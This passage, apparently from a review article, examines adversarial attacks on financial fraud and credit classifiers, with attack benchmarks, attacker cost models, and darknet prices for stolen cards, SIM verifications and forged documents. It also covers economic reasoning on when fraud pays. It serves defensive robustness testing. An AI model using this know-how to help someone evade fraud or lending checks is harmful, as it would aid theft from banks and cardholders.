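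Adversarial training greatly improved some models and made others unusable. When Simonetto and colleagues trained with ordinary PGD attacks, one network's accuracy on bad loans under CAA rose from zero to 63.0%, while another could no longer detect any bad loans, even without an attack. For foundation models, Djilani and colleagues replaced the labelled examples the network reads with attacked versions, without changing the network itself. This raised accuracy under attack on Lending Club from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. All these figures cover only the class the attacker wants to escape. A model that refused every applicant would score 100%, so a high figure after a defence is little evidence that the defence works unless the model still approves good borrowers.

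### Learning the rules from data

Writing rules by hand is slow and needs an expert for each dataset. CaFA, a system by Ben-Tov and colleagues, instead extracts them from the training data as denial constraints, a tool from database research. A denial constraint lists comparisons between two records that can't all be true together. When CaFA fixes one of the two as a real training record, the constraint becomes a rule about the other. In data from a bank's marketing campaigns, for instance, a client the bank has never contacted before can't have a result from an earlier campaign. CaFA accepts a rule even if up to 1% of the data breaks it, since otherwise one mistyped record could eliminate a useful rule.

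CaFA first uses a version of PGD adapted to tables to search for a record that fools the classifier. This search keeps whole numbers whole and categories valid, and it makes few and small changes as a proxy for low effort. If the resulting record breaks any of the mined rules, CaFA then passes it to Z3, a program that solves systems of logical conditions. CaFA lets Z3 change some of the features, starting with those that appear in the fewest rules, and Z3 searches for values that satisfy every rule. CaFA uses binary search to keep the number of these features small, because each additional change may undo the attack.

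Keeping more rules can exclude more invalid records, but it can also exclude more genuine ones. To measure this trade-off, Ben-Tov and colleagues counted how many genuine records obey all the rules and how many records the rules reject after a known relation is deliberately broken.

| Mined rules (bank data) | Genuine records accepted | Broken records rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
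| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

They chose 5,000. Even this set wrongly rejects about one genuine client in nine and lets through a quarter of the broken records.

They then measured the feasible success rate, the share of test records for which the attack produces a misclassified record that obeys the mined rules. They tested a standard neural network and TabNet, a network designed for tables, and gave MOEVA the same rules for comparison.

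| Task | Network | CaFA without the rules | CaFA | MOEVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | Standard | 47.4% | 58.5% | 43.5% |
| Phishing pages | TabNet | 30.0% | 44.1% | 37.3% |
| Bank marketing | Standard | 16.0% | 27.3% | 8.8% |
| Bank marketing | TabNet | 9.2% | 17.6% | 12.6% |
| Income prediction | Standard | 20.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% |
| Income prediction | TabNet | 22.0% | 43.7% | 30.7% |

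Plain PGD fooled the standard phishing detector every time, but only 0.3% of its records obeyed the rules.

These rates depend heavily on the rules. On the bank data, CaFA's success rate fell from about 78% with a poor set of rules to about 30% with a good one, so valid rules restrict an attacker, though less than earlier work suggested. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded in 2021 that such rules make classifiers markedly more robust, after their attacks on the phishing data succeeded at most 60% of the time. With the same kind of rules, CaFA succeeded 87.6% of the time.

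Obeying the mined rules also doesn't guarantee that an attacker can build the object a record describes. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 live phishing sites that their detector had caught and tried to edit each one by hand to match the record from the attack. They succeeded with up to about 55% of the sites. A version of CaFA without the mined rules, which only kept the changes few and small, did equally well because the mining had missed subtle relations between different percentages of links. The comparison is rough with so few sites, but it's the only one here that checks mined rules against real objects.

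Mining can show which values occur together in the data, but even better algorithms won't show which of those values a particular attacker can change. Someone who knows the business still has to decide, for example, that a borrower can misstate his income but can't edit his credit file.

### The same classifier under four test procedures

With FraudBench, Zeng and colleagues measured how much the handling of these limits affects the result. They trained neural networks on four financial datasets. On the three that have known rules, they attacked the network with CAPGD in four ways:

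1. **Unconstrained.** The attack ignores all rules.
2. **Filtered afterwards.** The attack is the same, but the tester discards invalid records at the end.
3. **Rules inside the attack.** After every step, the attack recalculates the loan instalment or restores each one-hot block to a single valid category.
4. **Rules inside, with frozen features.** The attack also leaves alone every feature the attacker can't touch.

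The network, the test records and the size of the allowed change stay the same throughout. The table shows how many records changed predicted class and obeyed all the rules, averaged over three runs. Each test set is 2% of the full data, about 26,800 loans for Lending Club and 11,800 transactions for IEEE-CIS.

| Procedure | Lending Club | IEEE-CIS |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 3.7 | 0 |
| Filtered afterwards | 3.7 | 0 |
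| Rules inside the attack | 2,071.0 | 93.7 |
| Rules inside, with frozen features | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

The unconstrained attack changed the Lending Club network's decision on thousands of records, but only about one in a thousand of them was valid, because nothing in the attack kept the instalment consistent. Once the attack did keep it consistent, most of its successful records were valid. A tester who ran the unconstrained attack and then filtered out invalid records would therefore have wrongly concluded that the network was almost impossible to attack.

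On Lending Club, valid records accounted for 2,071.0 changed decisions without freezing and 2,832.3 with it, even though freezing features leaves the attacker fewer options. Without freezing, valid records produced only 73.2% of the changed decisions, which implies a total of about 2,830. With freezing, the total was almost the same and every record was valid. The attack lost very little because the features a borrower controls were enough to change the decision. It also stopped breaking rules that the instalment repair doesn't cover, probably including the one on open and total accounts, because frozen features can't conflict with one another.

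On IEEE-CIS, the total number of changed decisions fell from about 198 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues explain that the network relies mostly on features the attacker can't change. Freezing those features therefore helps the defender only if they contain the useful information, which a bank can check for its own classifier.

These counts include changes in either direction, so some of the 2,832.3 may be good borrowers whom the attack pushed towards refusal, which no borrower would want. They also exclude changes of category. The L-infinity limit of 0.1 allows only fractional changes to one-hot columns, so the original category keeps the largest value, and by Zeng and colleagues' description the repair always restores it. The low figure for IEEE-CIS therefore shows resistance to small numeric changes, but not to a fraudster who buys a different card.

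The procedure can also affect which model a bank would choose. Zeng and colleagues ran a second attack that needs no gradient, so it also works on XGBoost. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network was the most robust of three models under the unconstrained attack and XGBoost was the least, but the order reversed after filtering.

### Which defences held up

Zeng and colleagues compared defences on four datasets. On three, they used the procedure with frozen features. The fourth contains card payments with anonymised columns and has no known rules, so they attacked it without constraints. They scored each model by the area under its precision-recall curve, which measures how well it ranks fraud or default above honest records. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of bad records, which is 0.035 on IEEE-CIS and 0.2 on Lending Club.

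| Dataset | No attack, no defence | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| Anonymised card payments | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

All columns after the first give scores under attack. Clipping pulls any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. It never helped, which makes sense because the attacker moves each feature by only a tenth of a standard deviation. The ensemble averages a logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network. It did best on the anonymised payments and very badly on IEEE-CIS and the simulated payments. Zeng and colleagues regard it more as a model comparison than a defence.

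Adversarial training was the best defence on the three datasets with rules. The gain on Lending Club was large and consistent. The undefended network ranked loans worse than chance under attack, while the adversarially trained one ranked them slightly better than the undefended network did without an attack. On IEEE-CIS the attack did little damage, and the gain was close to the variation between runs. The anonymised data contain so few frauds (0.17%) that scores vary widely between runs.

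### Valid records, but still a distance limit

AURORA, Silva and colleagues' testing tool, deals with invalid records after the attack. If a record's distance exceeds a threshold, AURORA lowers the weight of that attack, and it lowers the weight further by adding a penalty to the distance for each categorical feature with an impossible value. An invalid record below the threshold keeps its full weight. Silva and colleagues leave checks on relations between features to future work.

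HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images that uses only the classifier's decisions, was tested on a tree-based detector of network intrusions. Without constraints, it changed 81.8% of the predictions, but it produced absurd records, including values as high as 247,739 in columns that should hold 0 or 1. AURORA's weighting cut this success rate to 0.12%. A version of the attack that converted its results into valid categories and whole numbers changed 42.9% of the predictions, and the weighting did not reduce that rate.

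The weighting corrects the success rate of a bad attack, but it can make the classifier look safer than it is. In the worst case across several attacks, the detector scored 73 out of 100 for robustness when the attacks ignored the rules and 13 when they followed them. Silva and colleagues warn that testing with unsuitable attacks may lead users to misjudge a model in this way. Discarding invalid records in FraudBench had the same effect, and in both cases using an attack that produces valid records fixed the problem.

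Neither tool measures the attacker's costs. Zeng and colleagues describe their L-infinity limit of 0.1 as a first stress test and leave budgets based on money, profit and attacker cost to future work. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies, 34 of which used an Lp norm as part of the attack's objective. They single out one study, a 2020 attack on a credit-scoring system, for measuring success by how much money the bank lost.

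## Cost: what each change takes from the attacker

Security researchers were putting a cost on evasion years before anyone set a norm bound for attacks on neural networks. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, described a spammer who starts from the email that makes the best sales pitch for his product. Each edit that helps the email past a filter also makes it a weaker advertisement, and some edits hurt more than others. Removing the product's name, for instance, would probably cost him more than removing most other words. They wrote the total as

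$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x^a_i|,$$

where $x^a$ is the email he would ideally send and $a_i$ is the relative cost of changing feature i. This is a weighted L1 distance. In its simplest version every weight is 1, and the spammer just tries to add or disguise as few words as possible.

Lowd and Meek use one cost function for both what an attacker spends and what he gives up, such as a spammer's lost sales or the purchases a card thief forgoes to avoid detection. Later work separates the two and counts the attacker's reward as gain.

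Lowd and Meek show that when the cost is linear and the classifier adds up weighted numeric features, the cheapest attack changes only the feature that moves the score most per dollar. Suppose the attacker has to lower his score by 12 points. One feature lowers it by 3 points per unit and costs $1 per unit, while another lowers it by 4 points per unit and costs $2. He can pay $4 for four units of the first or $6 for three units of the second, and any mixture costs more than $4. Real attackers often can't rely on one feature, because its range is limited or each further unit costs more than the last.

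*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) had used a more flexible cost a year earlier. It sets a separate cost for every pair of old and new values of a feature, then adds up the costs of all the changes. This works for categories as well as numbers, and a change can cost more in one direction than in the other. The paper's spammer edits an email only if the total cost is less than what he gains by fooling the filter.

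### What a cost function can express

The cost function that Kireev and colleagues proposed in 2023 has nearly the same form. They write c(x, x') for what the attacker pays to turn record x into record x', and require only that it is never negative and is zero exactly when nothing changes. For their attacks and defences they add the assumption that costs add up across features:

$$c(x, x') = \sum_i c_i(x_i, x'_i).$$

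A norm is much more restrictive than a cost function. It works only on numbers, assigns the same length to a change and its reverse, and doubles whenever the change doubles. Its units depend on how the data was scaled. A cost function can assign a cost to switching from Android to iPhone, charge much more for lowering a number than for raising it, or climb steeply towards the top of a range. It can also be in dollars, which a fraud department can compare with the size of a payment.

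In the IEEE-CIS payment data, the attacker can change three features. Kireev and colleagues price a new card type at $20, their estimate of what a card cost on US darknet markets when they were writing. They guessed the other two prices from the effort involved. They assume $0.10 for changing the device type, which software can do easily, and $0.20 for a new email domain, which takes longer because the attacker usually can't automate the registration. The table compares these prices with the lengths of the same changes after one-hot encoding.

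| Change | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | $0.10 |
| Email domain | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | $0.20 |
| Card type | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | $20.00 |
| Device and email domain | 4 | 2 | 1 | $0.30 |
| All three | 6 | 2.45 | 1 | $20.30 |

L1 and L2 give the three single changes the same length. They also put the fourth row in the wrong order, because switching the device and email domain together is longer than switching the card but costs $0.30 instead of $20. An L1 limit of 3 would allow the attacker to buy a card but rule out the 30-cent combination.

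Kireev and colleagues test budgets of $1, $3, $10 and $30 on this dataset. Under this price list, no combination of changes costs between $0.30 and $20, so an attacker can produce exactly the same records with $1, $3 or $10, and only the $30 budget makes more records possible.

### A credit score that gets harder to raise

Home Credit includes credit scores from outside agencies, and Kireev and colleagues use them to show a price that isn't proportional to the change. Their borrower uses credit piggybacking. They assume that the person who shares an account with him has the maximum score of 1 and that each deal moves the borrower's score halfway to that maximum:

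$$x' = \frac{x + 1}{2}.$$

Each deal therefore halves the gap between the borrower's score and 1. After n deals the gap is

$$1 - x' = \frac{1 - x}{2^n}, \quad\text{so}\quad n = \log_2\frac{1 - x}{1 - x'}.$$

If one deal costs C, the total is

$$c(x, x') = C\,\log_2\frac{1 - x}{1 - x'}.$$

They set C at $10,000, which gives these costs:

| Score before | Score after | Distance | Deals | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
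| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | $10,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | $10,000 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 2.32 | $23,219 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 5.64 | $56,439 |

The first two changes cost the same, although one is five times as large as the other. The borrower can't reach a score of exactly 1, however much he spends. He also can't buy 0.32 of a deal, so getting from 0.50 to at least 0.90 takes three deals, which cost $30,000 and bring him to 0.9375. The formula therefore gives a lower bound on what he pays.

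A norm can still express the cost in this example if the defender first replaces each score x with log2(1 − x). The scores 0.50 and 0.75 then become −1 and −2, while 0.90 and 0.95 become −3.32 and −4.32. Both changes now have length 1, and the cost is C times the distance. Kireev and colleagues use this transformation in their training method. Under it, lowering a score is as expensive as raising it, but that hardly matters because a loan applicant has no reason to lower his score.

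They acknowledge that the model isn't fully realistic, since they can't know how the agencies calculate their scores, and they chose the $10,000 only as an example.

### The Home Credit price list

Kireev and colleagues use 33 features from Home Credit. They assume that an applicant can change 28 of them, and sort those 28 into six groups.

| What the applicant changes | Examples | Assumed cost |
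|---|---|---|
| Details that take negligible effort | Email, weekday or hour of the application | $0.10 each |
| Income | Total income | $1 per extra dollar |
| Phone details | Mobile or work phone | $10 each |
| Documents he can change for a while | Ownership of a car, housing, occupation | $100 each |
| Forged documents or permanent changes | Education, family status, children | $1,000 each |
| Outside credit scores | Piggybacking | $10,000 per deal |

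They call the scenarios behind their prices hypothetical. In this list, only the $10 for phone details is based on a market price, their estimate of what a SIM card cost on US darknet markets. They give the $1,000 as an example, and they price income by the dollar to show that their method can handle numeric features.

The income price is hard to defend as an estimate. An applicant pays $10,000 to claim an extra $10,000 a year, ten times the price of a fake university diploma. Forging a payslip should cost about the same whatever income it shows, and an applicant who really earns the extra money keeps it, so it isn't a cost. A flat price per forged document would be more plausible, and the cost function allows one.

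### Do the prices add up?

Adding up the prices of the changes is reasonable when the attacker has to buy each one separately. A new card doesn't come with a new email address, so a thief who wants both pays for both.

A stolen identity lets an attacker change several features at once for a single price. Suppose a thief applies for a loan in the name of someone whose education, family status, number of children, occupation and type of housing differ from his own. Under the Home Credit list, three of these changes cost $1,000 each and two cost $100 each, for a total of $3,200. If the identity cost $50, the list would overstate the thief's cost by a factor of 64.

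An honest change of paperwork can cause the same problem. Kireev and colleagues write that they avoid features that depend on one another, but six of the columns they price at $100 each compare the applicant's registered, home and work addresses. If an applicant lives and works in one city but is registered in another region, four of these columns record a mismatch. Registering at his home address changes all four at once, but the list puts the cost at $400 instead of $100.

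In both examples the sum is too high, which is the dangerous error for a defender, who needs a lower bound on the attacker's costs. Sums can also be too low. For example, a lender might accept one unusual detail in an application but phone the applicant if there are five.

The price of changing some features depends on the value of another feature. For the TwitterBot accounts, Kireev and colleagues list a single price of $0.025 per unit for the average number of likes per tweet, which can't be right for every account. Raising that average by one takes 1,000 extra likes for an account with 1,000 tweets but only ten for an account with ten tweets.

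Substitutes cause a similar problem in text. A spammer who replaces "cheap" with "inexpensive" makes one edit and keeps his message. But if each word has its own column, one column falls to 0 and another rises to 1, so an unweighted L1 cost counts two changes. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, criticised the usual Lp costs for ignoring such swaps and proposed a cost that groups equivalent features, such as synonyms. When every group contains one feature, their cost is the ordinary L1 distance.

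A more general remedy is to price the attacker's actions instead of the columns. If A is a set of actions that together turn x into x', the cost is that of the cheapest such set:

$$c(x, x') = \min_{A:\,x \to x'} \ \sum_{a \in A} \text{price}(a).$$

Buying an identity is then one action that changes five fields. If every action changes only one field, the formula gives the same result as adding up the column costs. Kireev and colleagues' initial definition allows such a cost, but their attack changes one feature at a time, so it would need extra moves for actions that change several features together. Someone would also have to list the actions, and finding the cheapest set takes more work than computing a sum.

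Attackers also share costs between records. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model of a cyberattack's value:

$$\text{value} = \text{profit per victim} \times \text{number of victims} - \text{cost of developing the attack}.$$

The development cost is the same for one victim as for a million, and a cost function of two records, x and x', has no obvious place for it. A $500 program that disguises the device type costs a thief $500 per payment if he uses it once, but $0.10 per payment if he uses it for 5,000 payments. The $0.10 on the IEEE-CIS list therefore makes sense for an attacker who works at scale but could be far too low for an amateur.

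### Ranking costs instead of pricing them

Many costs have no market price. Chen and colleagues (2021) asked experts to rank the difficulty of each change instead, and suggested five factors to consider. The first is economic, as when domain names cost less than servers. The other four are:

- **Functionality.** A website that secretly mines cryptocurrency in its visitors' browsers can't remove the mining function without losing its income.
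- **Suspiciousness.** A spammer who sends more tweets than 99% of users is easier to notice.
- **Direction.** A malware author can add redundant code libraries more easily than he can remove useful ones.
- **Starting point.** Changing a harmless file into an attack may cost a different amount from disguising a malicious one.

The expert then rates the cost of each change as negligible, low, medium or high, with separate ratings for raising and lowering a feature. For spam links on Twitter, Chen and colleagues rated features of the account, the tweet and the chain of redirections from the link to its final page.

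| Feature | Cost to lower | Cost to raise |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the chain covers around the world | High | Negligible |
| Number of continents in the chain | Medium | Negligible |
| Number of domains in the chain | Low | Negligible |
| Number of hashtags | Negligible | Low |
| Number of tweets from the account | Negligible | Medium |

An expert can give such ratings without knowing what criminals pay, and the ratings can reflect risk and lost function as well as money, but they still depend on judgement. In their general discussion, Chen and colleagues suggest a medium cost for raising the number of IP addresses because the attacker has to rent servers, but in their Twitter table they assign a negligible cost to raising the number in a chain.

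The categories are also relative, so they can't tell us whether one medium change costs more than three low ones, or whether either is worth making for a $200 payment. To use them in training, Chen and colleagues turn each category into a limit, expressed as a share of the feature's maximum value. Cheaper categories get wider limits:

$$x_j - l_j \ \le\ x'_j \ \le\ x_j + h_j.$$

Here l and h are the limits on lowering and raising feature j. These limits are tuned to balance accuracy against robustness, so the values for "low" and "medium" partly reflect what makes a good classifier.

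Kireev and colleagues object that separate limits for each feature ignore the attacker's total cost. An attacker who has spent up to the limit on one feature can still spend up to the limit on every other feature.

### Computing a cost from the data

Ben-Tov and colleagues wanted a cost that works on any table without an expert. Their CaFA system uses two measures. The first is a standardised L-infinity distance, which divides the change in each numeric feature by that feature's range R and takes the largest result:

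$$\max_i \left|\frac{\delta_i}{R_i}\right|.$$

The second is L0, the number of features changed. CaFA caps the first, normally at 1/30, and then reduces the second by repeatedly running the attack and freezing the feature that contributed least. The first measure is meant to limit how much effort the attacker needs for any one feature, and the second how many different kinds of effort he needs. CaFA presents this as a proxy for effort and, indirectly, for money.

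CaFA is more convenient because it takes the ranges from the data, whereas Ben-Tov and colleagues point out that Kireev and colleagues' method needs someone to set the prices by hand for each dataset. Counting the changed features also reflects some of the attacker's effort, since changing one feature usually takes less arranging than changing ten.

But a feature's range has little to do with how hard the feature is to change. If incomes in a dataset run from zero to $300,000, CaFA lets an applicant change his income by $10,000. Adding one applicant who earns $3 million raises that limit to $100,000 for everyone. The first measure also leaves out categories, so on IEEE-CIS a new device and a new card each count as one changed feature, and the $0.10 change again counts the same as the $20 one.

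Two earlier attacks on tabular data, which Kireev and colleagues describe, instead base the cost of changing a feature on its importance. They allow larger changes to features that correlate weakly with the outcome. This also needs no price list, but a feature can be important to a fraud detector and still be easy for a thief to change.

CaFA's measure is a sensible choice for a first test of an unfamiliar classifier because it requires no setup. A bank that wants to know whether an attack would be profitable needs the cost of each change in dollars, at least for the few features that most affect its classifier's output.

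### Where real prices could come from

Some of these prices are public. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, from December 2025, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily prices and stock levels of fake account verifications for more than 500 platforms. Most platforms ask a new user to enter a code sent by text message, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell access to these codes. According to *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, the study in *Science* behind the index, nobody had studied this market systematically before.

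Average prices in the year to July 2025 varied enormously by country:

| Country | Average price of a verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. Prices also varied by platform, from a worldwide average of $0.08 for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp. In the 30 days before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, probably because of higher demand. Any estimate of the cost of a new phone number should therefore specify the country, platform and date.

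In the Home Credit list, a SIM card costs $10. If a lender only checks that an applicant can receive a code, an attacker might need only a rented number, and $10 would be about 38 times the average American price in the index. If the lender calls back a month later, the attacker needs a number he can keep, and $10 may be closer to the real price. The index covers online platforms rather than lenders, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that the price depends on what the defender checks.

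Failed attempts also raise the attacker's cost above the listed price. When the University of Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another. If each attempt cost $0.10, with no refund for failures, a working account would cost about $0.48 from the first provider and at most $0.11 from the second. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM, because platforms now block many virtual numbers.

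Costs overlap in the same market because one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the card's cost by selling verifications for popular services such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from the rest. An attacker who buys ten verifications from a vendor pays for each one, whereas a vendor who runs his own bots pays for the SIM only once.

To estimate the price of stolen cards and forged documents, a bank could consult similar studies of underground markets or use its own fraud cases. Those cases record only what thieves took, but that can still put a ceiling on what they spent. If thieves keep buying new cards to make $15 payments, a card probably doesn't cost them $20. This reasoning fails if a thief uses the same card repeatedly or tests it with a small payment before trying a large one.

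### Generative AI and falling prices

Estimates of what each change costs an attacker go out of date when attackers find cheaper methods, and generative AI could make several changes cheaper. Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that criminals have had to choose between a generic attack on many victims and a tailored attack on a few, because tailoring takes human work. Language models can do some of that tailoring for every victim.

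They tested this on the Enron emails, a public collection of half a million messages from 150 employees of the energy company. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its hits were correct. A language model found more than 600, and over 95% of its hits were correct. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run on the whole collection, while the cheapest language models cost $60 to $100. By their calculation, the language model was worth the extra money if a password sold for more than $0.40 or a credit card number for more than $4.48.

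In early 2025, AI made this attack better but also more expensive. The researchers expected the price to fall, since a small model had already outperformed the original GPT-4 on this task at a hundredth of the price, but they acknowledged that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely. The experiment measures the cost of searching stolen emails, so it supports the general claim about tailored attacks but doesn't give a new estimate of the cost of changing any column in a loan application.

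The effect on tabular data should vary by feature. The $1,000 for a forged document pays largely for skilled work. If an image model can produce a convincing payslip or diploma for a few dollars, that figure is far too high wherever the lender only looks at the document. The $0.20 for an email domain may also be too high, because Kireev and colleagues justify it by the difficulty of automating registration, and an AI agent may be able to automate it.

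Prices that depend on something scarce should hold up better. A language model can write a fake account's messages, and the University of Cambridge page mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations, but each account still needed a phone number. Governments can also change such prices. After Russia banned third-party account registrations, vendors had stopped selling Russian verifications by September 2025. A British ban on SIM farms had not yet taken effect in December 2025. Similarly, if a lender checked income with the employer or the tax office instead of accepting a payslip, the safety of its classifier would no longer depend on the price of a good forgery.

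## Gain and profit: which attacks are worth making

With a price list, a bank can work out what an attack would cost, but not whether a thief would bother to make it. That also depends on what he gets if it succeeds. Kireev and colleagues call this the gain, g(x'), and define the attacker's utility as his profit from a successful attack:

$$u(x') = g(x') - c(x, x').$$

A utility-bounded attacker attacks only if this profit is at least τ (tau), a margin he sets at zero or more. He accepts any attack that at least breaks even when τ = $0, but needs a profit of at least $50 when τ = $50.

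### From a profit requirement to a spending limit

If the attacker can't change the gain, this requirement is the same as a separate spending limit for each record:

1. He goes ahead if g(x') − c(x, x') ≥ τ.
2. Nothing he changes affects the gain, so g(x') = g(x).
3. Rearranging gives c(x, x') ≤ g(x) − τ.
4. A cost is never negative, so if g(x) is less than τ, no attack on this record can reach the margin and the limit is zero.

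Together these give

$$\varepsilon(x) = \max(g(x) - \tau,\ 0).$$

A cost-bounded attacker can spend up to the same limit, ε, on every record, while a utility-bounded attacker will spend more on records that are worth more. Raising τ, the minimum profit a utility-bounded attacker will accept, makes him less dangerous because he passes up more attacks, whereas raising ε makes a cost-bounded attacker more dangerous. A defender who wants to withstand every profit-seeking attacker should therefore assume τ = $0.

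The formula determines which attacks the attacker would accept, but not which one he would choose. If the gain is constant, the most profitable attack on a record is the cheapest one that works. If that attack costs more than ε(x), the record is safe from him. An attacker who maximises profit therefore threatens the same records as one who takes the first acceptable attack he finds, but earns more from them.

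### Three payments and a $20 card

Suppose a thief can get a payment past the bank's classifier only by buying a new card for $20, and his gain is the amount of the payment. The last column adds a 30% chance that someone catches him after the classifier has let the payment through.

| Payment | Profit | Spending limit, τ = $0 | Spending limit, τ = $10 | Expected profit with a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
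| $15 | −$5 | $15 | $5 | −$9.50 |
| $25 | $5 | $25 | $15 | −$2.50 |
| $2,000 | $1,980 | $2,000 | $1,990 | $1,380 |

The $15 payment never covers the cost of the card. With τ = $0, the thief attacks the other two payments, and with τ = $10, he attacks only the largest.

A bank that tests its classifier with a flat limit of $10 would miss both profitable attacks, because the attacker in its test can't afford a card. It would conclude that the $2,000 payment is safe when a thief could make $1,980 from it. Raising the limit to $20 would include both attacks, but also the one on the $15 payment, which no profit-seeking thief would make, so no single limit gives the right answer for all three.

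The risk of being caught changes the result for the $25 payment. The thief pays for the card either way but receives the money only 70% of the time, so he expects 0.7 × $25 − $20 = −$2.50. He now needs a payment of at least $28.57 to break even. If q is the chance of being caught and L is any further loss he suffers when that happens, his expected profit is

$$(1-q)\,g(x) - qL - c(x, x').$$

If the penalty is as bad for him as losing $100, the break-even payment rises to $71.43. He still has a fixed spending limit for each record if q and L don't depend on what he changes. But if a new card makes a payment look more suspicious than a new email address does, his expected gain depends on which he changes, and step 2 of the derivation fails.

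The example also assumes that the thief knows the card will work before he buys it. Kireev and colleagues' attacker can query the classifier freely and discard any record that fails. A thief who has to buy each card to find out also pays for the ones that fail. If half the cards failed, he would need a payment of $40 to cover his costs, even with no risk of being caught later.

### When the attacker can change the gain

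A thief can often choose how much to steal, but whether stealing more increases his profit depends on what the larger payment costs him. If raising the amount by $1 also costs him $1, as Kireev and colleagues assume in a separate experiment, the extra gain and cost cancel out, so he would raise the amount only if that helped the payment get past the classifier.

With a stolen card, however, the thief is spending someone else's money. Raising a $15 payment to $2,000 costs him nothing extra, so the $20 card that lost him $5 now earns him $1,980. The formula's $15 limit for the original record is then far too low. A safer limit for a defender would use the largest amount the thief could take from the account instead of the amount in the record.

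An attacker's gain can also conflict with evading detection. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (Raff, Kukla and colleagues, 2025) studies companies that falsify their annual accounts. Such a company wants to report higher earnings per share, which attract investors, and a lower M-score, a widely used measure of how likely a company is to have manipulated its earnings. A score above −1.78 suggests manipulation.

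One term of the M-score is 4.679 times the gap between net income and operating cash flow, divided by total assets. If a company with $100 million in assets invents $5 million of income with no cash behind it, and nothing else changes, this term adds about 0.23 to its score. That would be enough to move the company from a safe-looking −1.95 to a suspicious −1.72. The company therefore has to make other changes to bring the score back down while keeping its balance sheet balanced.

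Standard attacks average the company's two goals, inflating its earnings and lowering its fraud score, and they rarely achieved both. Raff and colleagues' method concentrates on whichever goal has not yet been met, and it found about 20 times as many attacks that achieved both. In roughly half of cases, a company could inflate its earnings by 100–200% while cutting its fraud score by 15%; in the rest, it could achieve only one of the two. Raff and colleagues assume that the company would refuse any increase in its fraud score, however much it earned, whereas a utility-bounded attacker would accept more risk for enough money. They also limit the size of the accounting changes instead of assigning them a cost, so their results show that a company can increase its gain while better evading detection, but not that the fraud would be profitable.

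### Costs and budgets shared between attacks

The formula evaluates each record separately, so it ignores that an attacker can spread one cost over several records. In the example, a thief who pays $20 for a card loses $5 if it works for only one $15 payment, but makes $10 if it works for two.

A thief who pays $500 for a program that disguises his device, and then makes $5 on each payment, breaks even after 100 payments. If a tester charges the $500 to every record, no attack seems worthwhile. If she leaves it out, every attack does. The correct condition applies to the whole campaign. With F for the setup cost and i for each payment attacked, it is

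$$\sum_i \big(g(x_i) - c(x_i, x'_i)\big) - F \ge \tau.$$

Leaving out the setup cost is cautious for a defender, since it can only make the attacker look stronger. It's also realistic for an attacker who already owns the program.

A limited budget has the opposite effect. Suppose a thief has $40 and could make four fraudulent payments, of $25, $60, $300 and $2,000, each requiring a new $20 card. All four would be profitable, so the formula predicts four attacks, but he can afford only two. He would take the two largest and make $2,260. If the first attack pays out before he needs the next card, he can use the proceeds to pay for the rest, and the budget hardly matters. It matters more for loans, where he may wait weeks for a decision.

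The formula also assumes that the attacker can raise as much money as he stands to gain. In the Home Credit experiments, one value of the margin τ is $300,000, so the attacker can spend up to $200,000 to get a $500,000 loan. That is enough for 20 credit piggybacking deals at the assumed price of $10,000 each, but few people who plan to default on a loan have $200,000 to spend beforehand. If B is the most he can raise for one attack, a better limit is the smaller of B and g(x) − τ.

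Kireev and colleagues consider a similar case in an appendix, where the attacker maximises his profit under a flat budget. In preliminary experiments, the results differed only marginally from those for an ordinary cost-bounded attacker. They see the profit-maximising attacker as a middle ground, because he knows that a $1,000 record is worth more than a $10 one but can't spend more on it.

### Putting a figure on the gain

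Kireev and colleagues set the gain for Home Credit to the full loan amount, which is too high for anyone who makes some repayments. For example, a $10,000 loan at 1% a month, repaid over 36 months, has monthly instalments of $332.14. A borrower who defaults after a year of payments has repaid $3,985.68, so his gain is about $6,014.

A borrower who repays everything still benefits from approval, but by much less. If his only other offer were the same loan at 2% a month, he would pay $392.33 a month instead. Approval would save him about $2,167 over three years, so he would spend at most roughly that much to get it. Using $10,000 for both borrowers sets their spending limits far too high, which is cautious but can make the classifier less accurate.

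The amount of a payment can also overstate the gain. A thief who buys a phone with a stolen card may have to resell it for half its price. At that rate, if the card cost him $20, a $25 purchase brings in $12.50 and leaves him with a $7.50 loss. He needs a purchase of at least $40 to break even.

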